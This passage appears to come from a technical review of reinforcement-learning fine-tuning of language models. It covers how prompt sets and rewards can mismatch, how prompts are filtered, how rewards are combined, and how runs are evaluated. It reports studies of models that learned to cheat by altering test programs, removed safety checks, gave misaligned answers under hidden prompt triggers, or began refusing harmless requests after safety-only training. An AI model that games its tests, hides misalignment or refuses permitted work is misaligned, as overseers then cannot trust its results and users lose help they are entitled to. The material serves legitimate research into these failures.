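Toxicity changed little because the training stages had opposite effects. The preferred responses contained some toxic text, with an average toxicity score of 0.13, and imitating them made the models slightly more toxic. The rejected responses were more toxic, averaging 0.18, so learning from the difference between the two made the models less toxic again.

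Li and colleagues think that the models agreed with stereotypes because training had made them agree with users in general. The same habit could explain their higher ethics scores. The ethics test asked whether each act was against human morality, and every act was wrong, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. In the stereotype test, always answering "yes" gives the worst possible score. A habit of going along with requests would also explain why the models revealed private information when a user asked for it.

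### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

If an instruction in the training prompts explains a behaviour, the behaviour may not spread to prompts without that instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Inoculation Prompting* by asking for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterwards.

One of their four tests concerned toxicity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate persuasive but toxic replies from an online debating forum. The training prompts asked for a mean or harassing response, and the researchers tried five wordings of this request. Four of them produced a model that was less toxic on ordinary prompts than one trained without the request, even when the researchers told that second model to behave well in the test. Unrelated instructions, such as "Answer in English", worked less well. The other three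 tests, on cheating in programming, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, and agreement with users' mistakes, gave similar results.

The first-order formula suggests a reason. In the toy policy, the gradient for a response with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$. If an instruction raises the probability of a rude reply from 1% to 60%, this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.40, so each rude example changes the parameters less. Consistent with this, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted trait before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. The method is also sensitive to wording, as telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was. According to Anthropic's blog post on the method, repeating the training data more often sometimes weakened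 the effect.

All four tests used supervised training, and Wichers and colleagues left RL for future work. In RL, an instruction to be vague would make the policy write vague answers more often, which the reward could then reinforce. Jose and Stastny point out that such prompts can make a model learn to cheat faster.

The method has nevertheless worked in some RL runs. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat but became no more misaligned than models that never learned to cheat. Training models before RL on about 56,000 documents with the same message did not work. These models produced favourable statements about cheating but ended up more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues, who found no measurable benefit from the prompts in the models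 they tested.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clear example of a learned behaviour that depends on the prompt. Two models learned to solve arithmetic puzzles in a setting where they could cheat by changing the test program. They cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included an extra sentence during training, but the cheating almost disappeared once the researchers removed that sentence.

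### Effects that stay local, or seem to

Other effects have stayed mostly within the tasks used in training, without any special prompt. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on mathematics prompts damaged OLMo 3's performance mostly in mathematics. Sarangi and Salam found gains only on the theory-of-mind datasets used in training.

How far an effect seems to spread also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues examined a version of o3-mini that had learned through RL to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% on their 44 questions, which showed no sign of a wider effect, but more specific tests did. Compared with a model trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, it more often confidently answered questions it lacked the tools to answer and removed safety checks.

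The wording of a test can hide an effect in the same way. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to imitate a set of recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers gave the same questions a maritime setting, 4.3% of answers were misaligned if the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% if the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 90% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were ordinary conversations. Misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% on standard questions but reached 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

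Dubiński and colleagues also found that after training with an inoculation prompt, prompts of a similar form can bring the bad behaviour back, even when they have the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the models learned from their own outputs, as they do in RL. Cheating nearly disappeared in *Countdown-Code*, but that result may therefore hold only for prompts that don't resemble the extra sentence.

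A model can learn to tie a behaviour to features of a prompt that its developers never noticed. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, and it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. In both cases, the form of the question seems to have triggered a behaviour suited to other prompts. Most such failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. In Tülu 3, whose training data is public, Murray and colleagues could often trace the failures to accidental patterns in the supervised examples, and later RL had not removed these failures.

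Social IQa questions have a very regular form, with a sentence or two about a named person followed by a short question. A policy that learned to be vague on them might also be vague on other prompts with that form, on prompts about conflict between people, or on questions in general. In the first case, the vagueness would rarely appear outside the benchmark. In the second, it would affect users who ask for advice about a quarrel with a friend, but would not show up in a test on legal or programming questions.

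The evidence so far suggests that a habit such as vagueness would spread more easily than a skill such as social reasoning. A writing style or a willingness to cheat can appear in an answer to almost any prompt, but much of what models learned from theory-of-mind questions seems to have been specific to the datasets. There are exceptions, such as the broad gains that Wu, Lei and colleagues found with *Social-R1*. No study has compared how a habit and a skill spread within the same run.

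## How can prompts be chosen and rewards assigned so that they match?

Before training starts, a developer can test whether a prompt set suits a reward by generating some responses and scoring them. If the reward hardly varies, or varies for the wrong reasons, the developer can change the prompts or the reward.

### A pilot before training

A pilot needs only the policy, the prompts and the reward:

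1. Draw about 1,000 prompts at random from the prompt set.
2. Generate 8 to 16 responses to each, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Score every response with the reward that training will use.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the scores for each prompt.
5. Estimate the reward's noise, and set aside the prompts whose spread is no larger.
6. Read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to the prompts that remain.

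*Stockmark-Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-JapanDocReader* (2026) describes a similar filter for a model that turns documents into structured text. Besides prompts whose responses score nearly the same, it drops prompts with a very high average score, which the model has already mastered, and prompts with a very low average score, because the task may be impossible or the reference answer wrong. The developers also corrected the reward so that it no longer depended on the order of a document's elements. This removed some noise from the spread in scores, leaving it smaller but more meaningful.

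A toxicity classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring a response twice does not reveal its noise. A developer can instead reword some responses without making them more or less polite, and measure how far the scores move. If noise and real differences are independent, their variances add, so subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance gives an estimate of the real variance. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, an observed spread of 0.012 becomes an estimated real spread of about 0.007, while a spread of 0.34 hardly changes. *p1* (2026) makes a similar subtraction when choosing test questions for comparing system prompts, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation. It ranks questions by the remaining variance rather than by the ratio of signal to noise, which proved unstable.

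Even a reward model trained on human judgements has trouble with small differences between responses. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, a safety reward model picked the response people preferred in 94.3% of pairs when people rated that response significantly better, but in only 55.3% when they rated the difference negligible.

The last step of the pilot, reading the responses, is necessary because a systematic error can also produce a wide spread of scores. If the low-scoring answers about Omar and the glass of wine are the ones that mention his religion, the prompt will pass every statistical test, but training on it will still teach the model the wrong thing. Reading the responses also shows whether the better answers get the higher scores.

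Suppose the pilot finds a real spread on 2% of social prompts. A batch of 128 random prompts would then contain about 2.6 useful ones on average, and about 7.5% of batches ($0.98^{128}$) would contain none. On the other 125 or so prompts, GRPO would mostly amplify noise. To fill a batch with useful prompts, we would have to draw about 6,400 prompts and, with eight responses each, generate 51,200 responses for one training step. A larger pilot of 10,000 prompts with 16 responses each would take 160,000 responses, about as many as three such steps. It would find roughly 200 useful prompts, but training would use them all in less than two steps and then have to repeat them.

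By chance, the pilot will miss some useful prompts and can admit useless ones. If one answer in 20 to a question is rude, a group of eight answers contains no rude ones 66% of the time, and a group of 16 contains none 44% of the time. If the noise threshold lets through 5% of prompts with no real spread, 49 of the 980 useless prompts in a sample of 1,000 will pass, along with at most 20 useful ones. Generating new responses to the prompts that passed and repeating the test would cut the 49 useless prompts to two or three.

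The results also go out of date, because the policy's responses change during training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to keep them current. Some methods reuse the rewards from earlier training steps, which takes almost no extra compute. Others generate a few trial responses to each prompt at every step, then use the rest of the budget on the prompts whose trial responses vary most.

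An automatic filter can hide a mismatch if it only compares prompts with one another. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues compared rules that keep a fixed share of prompts with the highest variance, those above some fraction of the maximum, or the smallest set that accounts for a given share of the total. They point out that the fixed-share rule still keeps prompts when nearly all have almost no variance. The other two rules are also relative, so any of the three would select training prompts even from a set with nothing but noise. A threshold based on the measured noise would reject the whole set.

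### Low scores and wide spreads

Developers have long looked for prompts that provoke the behaviour they want to remove, as Hugging Face did with its toxicity filter. The final stage of RL for *GLM-4.5* (2025), a large Chinese open model, targeted faults such as mixing languages or repeating text. These faults often appeared in under 1% of outputs, so penalising them on general prompts was inefficient. The developers instead collected prompts that were likely to trigger them.

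A low average score is a tempting way to find such prompts, but it is different from a wide spread. These toxicity rewards are invented:

| Question | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Sam call Jo? | 0.30, 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| Why did Jo walk out on Sam? | 0.99, 0.98, 0.40, 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.25 |

Every answer to the question about what Sam called Jo has to repeat the insult, so all of them score badly and the policy can learn little from them. The other question has a much higher average score, but one of its answers scores clearly worse, so the policy can learn to avoid it.

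Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected prompts whose responses received low scores from the reward model. Adding five million new prompts to an existing set of one million had not improved the trained model. The reward model compared each response with a reference, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, they found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and had exploited the reward model. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

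Their method, Pre-PPO, scores the model's responses to the new prompts, normalises the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing, and keeps the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts. They added these to the original million prompts and trained again. On the harder of their two test sets, a model with about 150 billion parameters scored 35.1, compared with 34.0 when trained on the original prompts alone. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave worse results than keeping 10%.

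Pre-PPO addresses a reward that is easy to exploit on some prompts. Its low scores were informative because the reference gave them a fixed meaning, but a toxicity reward has no reference. Normalising by domain prevents prompts on gloomy subjects from dominating the selection, but it could also hide a mismatch between the prompts and the reward. A set of harmless social questions would still have a lowest-scoring tenth, even if every answer in that tenth scored 0.98.

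Apple (2025) chose prompts for training its own language models by how reliable the reward was likely to be. People grading pairs of responses disagreed roughly 20–30% of the time, usually on subjective, difficult or obscure prompts. Apple trained an extra reward model to predict where the different kinds of human label would be consistent, then chose the prompts with the highest predicted consistency from each group of similar prompts. The new prompt set raised human satisfaction by 1.3–2.0% over the previous version. The two sets may have differed in other ways, so the gain may not be due to the selection method alone.

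### Rewriting prompts that do not separate responses

If too few prompts produce a useful spread, a developer can make the existing ones harder. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model learning to follow instructions. A larger model acts as the tutor and also scores responses against a list of criteria for each prompt. At the start of each pass through the data, the tutor compares two responses to a prompt from the model being trained. If it can't tell which is better, it adds a requirement to the prompt and matching criteria to the list, while keeping the original request and criteria.

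In one example, the prompt asked for a friendly email to an employee whose daughter had been ill, with a reminder about doctor's notes. Every response scored 100. The tutor then added a request to name the company policy that required the note, and scores on the original criteria averaged 92.5, with a standard deviation of 14.9. But the prompt didn't give the policy's name. The response that scored 100 left a placeholder for it, and another that named no policy scored 60. The email with the placeholder isn't obviously better, so a wider spread of scores is not always more useful.

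The method raised the average score on three instruction-following benchmarks from 49.1 before training to 52.0, compared with 50.5 for training on the unchanged prompts. On a slightly different average, picking prompts by pairwise comparison scored 43.2, picking them by low variance scored 42.5, and adding requirements to random prompts scored 42.8. These gaps are small, and the standard errors Kim and colleagues report leave out the variation between training runs because they come from repeated tests of one trained model.

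The prompts that the tutor left unchanged had an average reward of 78 and an average standard deviation of 10, compared with 91 and 6 for those it made harder. Prompts with lower average rewards also had more widely spread rewards here because few prompts were too hard for the policy to ever answer well.

A developer could apply the same idea to a toxicity reward by adding requests that invite rudeness, such as asking for an answer in the voice of Alex's exasperated flatmate. This would probably make the toxicity scores vary more, but the model would still get no extra reward for a better inference about Alex.

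### Selecting prompts without the reward

Some methods avoid the cost of scoring by ignoring the reward altogether. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, present LIFT, which measures how much a question affects the model's own answer. The model writes the first $K$ tokens of an answer, always choosing the most probable next token. LIFT then computes

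$$\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t\mid \varnothing,\,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $\varnothing$ stands for the same template with the question removed. A high total means that the answer would have been much less likely without the question. LIFT keeps the prompts with the highest totals.

Jiang and colleagues tested LIFT on mathematics with two 1.5-billion-parameter models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it chose 56 problems from a pool of 1,389. Training on these gave an average accuracy of 40.6%, compared with 39.3% for 56 random problems and 40.1% for the whole pool. With seven problems from a smaller pool, LIFT did slightly worse than random selection. GRESO, which trains on the full pool but skips problems whose past rewards suggest a tie, reached 41.2% using the larger pool.

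LIFT often picks problems that are too hard to learn from. It chose 28 problems for the other model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the model failed all 16 attempts on 16 of them. Such a problem gives no gradient until the model happens to solve it.

LIFT selects prompts without using the reward, so it would choose the same social questions for a toxicity score, a correctness score or a random score. It can make a well-matched run more efficient, but it can't detect a mismatch. A developer who uses it would still need to run the pilot on the prompts it selects.

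### What harmless prompts are for

With a toxicity reward, any filter based on the spread of rewards will discard most harmless prompts. This is efficient, but if only provocative prompts remain, the policy can earn nearly the full reward by refusing everything, since refusals are non-toxic. The training data would then contain no ordinary questions to show the developer that the policy refuses those too.

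In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen when they used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on harmful requests, with a reward for safe answers. The reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model then refused harmless requests too. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that the question might be about injuring another player and declined to explain.

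Lambert recalls that several chat models released in 2023 refused harmless requests because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Linux process. He notes that such refusals have become less common as developers have gained better control over their models and built benchmarks to detect the problem. The football example shows that a narrow choice of prompts can bring the problem back.

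Adding harmless prompts back to training does little to help if the reward still measures only safety. A refusal and a useful answer both score close to 1, so the reward does not train the policy to answer. A KL penalty would help a little, because the reference model presumably answered most of these prompts, but many recent runs use a weak one or none. Harmless prompts need a reward that scores a refusal lower than a good answer.

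### A different reward for each kind of prompt

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues therefore assigned rewards by prompt type. Their recipe, TARS, works as follows:

- For harmful requests, a moderation service scores the answer for harassment, violence and other categories. If the highest score is below 0.1, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 1 minus the highest score.
- For harmless requests, the reward comes from a general model of human preferences, which judges how well the answer does the task.
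- Some of the harmless requests look harmful, such as one for a tutorial on running a clearly labelled parody account of a public figure. They also get the preference reward.

Every response must follow a set format to earn any reward. The researchers chose the 0.1 threshold to give the model more freedom to explore, but it also turns near-ties between safe answers into exact ties, which give GRPO no basis for ranking those answers.

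Raising the share of harmful requests from 10% to 90% made the models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. Adding requests that only looked harmful reduced refusals without making the models less safe. Using the preference reward on harmful requests too, instead of assigning them a separate reward, gave a similar balance between safety and refusal, though over a narrower range. The preference reward also scores helpfulness, so a blanket refusal does not get the highest score.

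Large developers also assign rewards by prompt type. Apple sorts prompts into four categories. A reward model scores responses to text prompts and to prompts that combine images with text, while a rule-based check grades answers to mathematics problems and to scientific questions about images.

*Llama 2* used an earlier version of the idea, with a switch between two reward models:

$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ has a safety tag or } R_{\text{safety}}(x,y)<0.15\\ R_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

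The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The 0.15 threshold was meant to catch unsafe responses to the prompts they hadn't tagged. On a test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of all the unsafe responses. Each reward model was more accurate than the other on its own subject. On comparisons about helpfulness, the safety model was right 56.2% of the time, little better than chance, while the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time.

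With this switch, the policy could learn to prefer an unsafe response to a safe one. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 keeps that score as its reward, while a safe but useless response could get 0.05 for helpfulness.

In the running example, a developer could keep the toxicity reward for sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, check answers to Social IQa questions against the official ones, and use a preference reward for ordinary requests. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the three rewards would not need a common scale. With Dr. GRPO, which does not rescale, a reward that runs from 0 to 100 would far outweigh one that runs from 0 to 1.

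The drawback is that each prompt gets only one kind of supervision. If the reward for social questions depends only on correctness, "She will mop up the damn mess" gets the same reward as the polite version. A developer who wants an answer to be both correct and polite has to combine the rewards.

### Adding a task reward to the toxicity reward

The simplest way to combine the correctness and toxicity rewards is to add them. In the group of four answers about Alex, each sensible answer gets 1 point for correctness and each foolish one gets 0, and each answer's total is this score plus the toxicity reward from before. The last column shows the alternative, which is to normalise each reward separately within the group and then add the results.

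| Response | Toxicity reward | Correctness | GRPO advantage, toxicity reward only | GRPO advantage, sum of rewards | Separately normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She will mop it up. | 0.98 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| She will taste the food. | 0.97 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| She will run around in the mess. | 0.98 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| She will mop up the damn mess. | 0.55 | 1 | −1.7 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

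Both ways of combining the rewards make the foolish answers less likely, which the toxicity reward alone did not. When the rewards are summed, training reinforces the correct answer that contains a swear word, because being right adds 1 point and swearing subtracts only 0.43. Normalising the rewards separately puts them on the same scale, and training then suppresses that answer. A developer could also suppress it with the sum by giving the toxicity reward a weight above about 1.6, but the necessary weight differs from group to group.

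Several studies describe this interaction between weights and scales. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the reward with the largest scale dominates the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports that weights were extremely hard to tune for an image generator trained on two rewards with different scales. Training on either reward alone made the other worse, while normalising them separately improved both. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewards can also cancel out. If the correct answers lose as much for rudeness as they gain for being correct, the totals are nearly equal, and GRPO amplifies the remaining noise.

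*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed normalising each reward separately, then rescaling across the whole batch. The method was tested on a model that had to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Accuracy averaged 32.8% with this method and 30.2% with GRPO on the summed rewards. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation gave 29.3%, and the model never learned the format. This may be partly because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, while the format reward ran from 0 to 1.

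Separate normalisation has a serious weakness with a toxicity reward. Suppose four polite answers have toxicity rewards of 0.996, 0.995, 0.997 and 0.996, and only the first two are correct. If the two rewards are summed and then normalised, the advantages are about +1, +1, −1 and −1, because the tiny differences in toxicity hardly count. With separate normalisation, they are +1.0, −0.4, +0.4 and −1.0. Training would suppress a correct answer and reinforce a wrong one because of a difference of 0.002 in the classifier's output. As with the earlier near-tie, adding 0.01 to each standard deviation fixes this. The sum is only safer while correctness varies. Once all four answers are correct, only their toxicity rewards differ, and GRPO amplifies those differences again.

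Even well-scaled rewards can compete if one is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell at first. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit.

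Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. Separate normalisation raised the larger model's accuracy on a competition exam from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before RL, the model scored 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit.

A polite chat model is in a similar position on social questions, since it earns almost the full toxicity reward from the start and has more to gain from better answers. A developer could reward politeness only when the answer is correct, so that vague or foolish answers earn nothing for their tone. But the reward would then not encourage politeness in wrong answers. If avoiding abuse matters more than accuracy, the developer should instead reward correctness only when the toxicity score is below a threshold. Both versions require a way to check the answers, and the official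 answers for Social IQa are an imperfect check.

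## How can one test what a mismatched run has learned?

Developers usually judge a run by whether the reward rises during training. In the running example, where a toxicity reward scores answers to social questions, the average reward might rise from 0.980 to 0.990. The increase could come from fewer insults, shorter answers, or the model better exploiting the classifier's quirks. To find out which, a developer needs other runs for comparison and tests that were not used in training.

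### Why a rising reward is not enough

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, called the general problem objective mismatch. They took the term from a branch of RL in which an agent learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. In that setting, the most accurate predictions don't always lead to the best plans. In fine-tuning on human feedback, developers build the reward model, train the policy and choose the evaluations largely separately, then assume that as the reward rises, the model will also do better on the evaluations. Lambert and Calandra pointed out that nobody had proved this, and recommended changing one part at a time, for instance by keeping the evaluations fixed while studying rewards.

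*DR Tulu*, for example, compares two runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write research reports. Another language model scored each report against a list of criteria. One run started directly from Qwen3-8B, and the other started from a copy that had first been trained to imitate about 16,000 examples from GPT-5. The run without imitation earned a higher training reward but did much worse on later benchmarks, and it used its search tools far more often.

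The developers suggest that the benchmarks used different criteria and judges from those in training. They also suspect that a weak policy's reports may all be poor, so the judge chooses between them on superficial features. Something similar could happen with four equally polite answers about Alex and the spilled food. Among runs that started from the same model, though, a higher training reward usually came with better benchmark scores.

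### A crossed experiment

A developer can separate the effects of the prompts and the reward by training the same model on every combination of two prompt sets and three rewards, then comparing the resulting models with the untrained one.

| Prompts | Task reward | Toxicity reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa questions | Is the chosen answer right? | How polite is the written answer? | Toxicity rewards in shuffled order |
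| Abusive comments | Is the verdict on the comment right? | How polite is the reply? | Toxicity rewards in shuffled order |

The sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts have no correct continuation, and rewarding similarity to the original web text would favour toxicity whenever that text was toxic. Jigsaw's abusive comments, which have human labels, replace these openings. The prompt can ask the policy to write a one-sentence reply to a comment and then judge whether most raters called the comment toxic. The task reward checks the judgement, and the toxicity classifier scores only the reply. Social IQa prompts can take the same form, asking for a sentence about what Alex will do and then a choice among the three answers. A pilot would show whether the replies to abusive comments vary enough in toxicity to be useful.

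To create the random reward, the developer can compute the toxicity rewards for each group of responses and shuffle them within the group. The advantages are then the same size as with the toxicity reward but unrelated to what the policy wrote.

All runs should share the starting model, learning rate, batch size, KL penalty, response length limit and number of steps. Even so, one policy may move much further from the reference model than another, and a reward that only changes the policy faster could then look more harmful. The developer should therefore save each policy regularly and compare the runs both after the same number of steps and at the same KL divergence, measured on a common set of prompts. Each combination also needs several runs with different random seeds. With five seeds, that would mean 30 runs in total.

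The tests should cover:

- **Social reasoning:** accuracy on unused Social IQa questions and on a second benchmark, plus ratings of the written answers, since a policy could write something vague and still choose the right option.
- **Toxicity:** scores from a second classifier with different training data, and human ratings of a sample, on both harmless and provocative prompts.
- **Refusal and evasion:** how often the model declines or avoids harmless questions.
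- **Length:** the average number of words in each kind of response.
- **General ability:** knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

Combining separate measurements into one score could hide a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) found in a preliminary test that an overall score for seven traits did not change, although two of the traits had shifted.

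Reasoning before answering can also hide a change in a model. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B by imitation on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers it did not need. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful advice turned them down only 1.2 percentage points less often than a version trained on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the difference was 30.4 points. Developers should therefore test reasoning models in both modes.

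Kaplan also asked each model every question twice. The two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points on this test, even though the model had not changed. Testing the untrained model twice would give the crossed experiment a similar baseline.

### What the results would mean

| Explanation | Expected result of training on social questions with a toxicity reward |
|---|---|
| No learning | All scores stay close to the untrained model's, although the same reward reduces toxicity when the prompts are abusive comments |
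| Noise | The model changes, and the shuffled reward changes it in similar ways |
| Proxy feature | Answers become, say, vaguer in every run, but not with the shuffled reward, and raters find little or no reduction in rudeness |
| Real detoxification | The second classifier and human raters both find fewer rude answers, even among answers of similar length |
| Spread | A change in answers to social questions also appears in answers to, say, legal questions |

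More than one explanation can be true. A policy might become both politer and vaguer on social questions, and only the vagueness might spread.

A model may have learned something even if the result is not statistically significant, because the test may have been too small to detect it. Kaplan instead reports how large a change is still consistent with the data. If the 90% confidence interval for a change in accuracy runs from −1.2 to +1.2 points, a developer can reasonably rule out changes larger than 1.2 points, but not a fall of one point.

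The shuffled reward does not reproduce the classifier's recurring errors. In an extra set of runs, one could add 0.01 to the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, which reduces the influence of groups whose scores are nearly equal. If most of the change then disappears, it probably came from tiny score differences. In that case, if the original runs all changed in the same direction and the shuffled ones did not, a consistent bias in the classifier is a more likely cause than chance.

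The developer also needs to compare any rise in social accuracy with the result from the shuffled reward, because random rewards have improved some models' mathematics scores. If accuracy rises equally with both rewards, the toxicity scores did not cause the improvement. If accuracy falls only with the toxicity reward, that would suggest that correct answers tend to get worse toxicity scores than wrong ones. The developer can check this in responses saved from the model before RL fine-tuning.

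The runs with a task reward show whether the tests can detect better social reasoning. Social IQa may not detect it, as the tiny gain in *Social-R1* suggests. Even people scored only 87% and 84% when Sap and colleagues tested them on samples from its two held-out sets. A second benchmark is therefore necessary.

### How many questions and runs are needed

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions. If each model answers its own random sample of questions once, the number per model is

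$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change to detect and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two models' scores. The constant 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$.

For accuracy near 70%, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The other rows below use the same formula.

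| Change to detect | Responses per model |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls from 70% to 68% | 8,200 |
| Average toxicity changes by 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.03 | 570 |
| Share of rude answers falls from 5% to 2.5% | 900 |
| Share of rude answers falls from 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |

Social IQa is too small for the first of these. Its development set has 1,954 questions and its test set has 2,224, together about half the required number. With the development set alone, a developer could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such comparisons, likewise warns that a 2-point gap on a few thousand questions is often within the noise.

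The requirement for average toxicity is much easier to meet, though a test with only 11 dialogues, as in the summary exercise, could reliably detect only changes of about 0.036 or more. The last two rows show that provocative test prompts help because halving the share of rude answers is far easier to detect when rude answers are common.

Testing whether a reward has a different effect on the two prompt sets takes more data, because the test compares two changes, each with its own error. Detecting a 2-point difference between two changes in accuracy would take about 16,500 questions per model.

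Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Suppose training turns 6% of answers from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and the variance of the difference is about 0.10, compared with 0.42 for independent samples. The developer needs about 1,950 questions, which is almost exactly the size of the development set. If training changed 20% of answers instead of 10%, with the same 2-point drop, the developer would need about 3,900.

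Some answers change only because of random sampling. When the *DR Tulu* developers ran GPT-4.1 twice on 300 questions with a search tool, 29.3% of its final answers differed. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by making the model's sampling less random, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can even add noise.

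Related questions provide less information than independent ones. Miller found that the true standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, was about three times the usual estimate. Sap and colleagues built Social IQa's situations from a pool of short events and kept situations based on the same event in the same part of the dataset. A developer should therefore group the test questions by event when calculating the standard error.

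All these calculations compare two particular trained models, but a claim about a reward also has to allow for variation between runs with the same reward. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs with different seeds had a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.5 points for one model and 0.7 for another, averaged over five benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 0.7, five runs per condition could reliably detect a change of about 1.4 points. Response length varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 12% of the average, so slightly shorter answers in one run would be weak evidence of a proxy feature.

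Other kinds of training can vary far more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 7.7-point range in accuracy across three seeds of the same supervised fine-tuning run, which is larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method. If RL runs varied that much, detecting a 2-point effect would take roughly 80 runs per condition. A developer should therefore repeat one condition a few times before planning the full experiment.

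### Recovering the reward from the model's behaviour

The tests above can find only the changes a developer thought to measure. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward that would explain the trained model's behaviour.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which they had trained to be less toxic using PPO and a toxicity classifier. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before RL, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher. This reward was a single layer on top of the original model, whose parameters stayed fixed.

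The recovered rewards classified comments as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only 50% of the toxic ones, which would give about 75% accuracy on a balanced set.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the 70-million-parameter model, the share of toxic responses to RealToxicityPrompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2% with the recovered reward and to 6.7% with the original reward. The larger model improved only slightly with either reward, from 23.7% to about 22%.

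For a mismatched run, the method's main weakness is its choice of pairs. Every pair contrasts a non-toxic output with a toxic one, so the fitted reward will pick up toxicity whatever else the policy learned. If the policy had also become vague, the method could not separate vagueness from low toxicity. The method also failed on the smaller model, whose toxicity RL had barely changed. The recovered reward did no better than chance, and training with it increased toxicity. RL with a toxicity reward on harmless social questions may well change toxicity just as little.

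Even with better pairs, many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified comments about equally well but gave quite different scores, some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly favouring non-toxic text. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses this ambiguity with Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to the possible rewards. In *Learning from Failures* (2025), Patel, Bou and colleagues concentrate on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report that this brings the recovered reward closer to the true one. Most pairs of polite answers would fall into one of these two groups.

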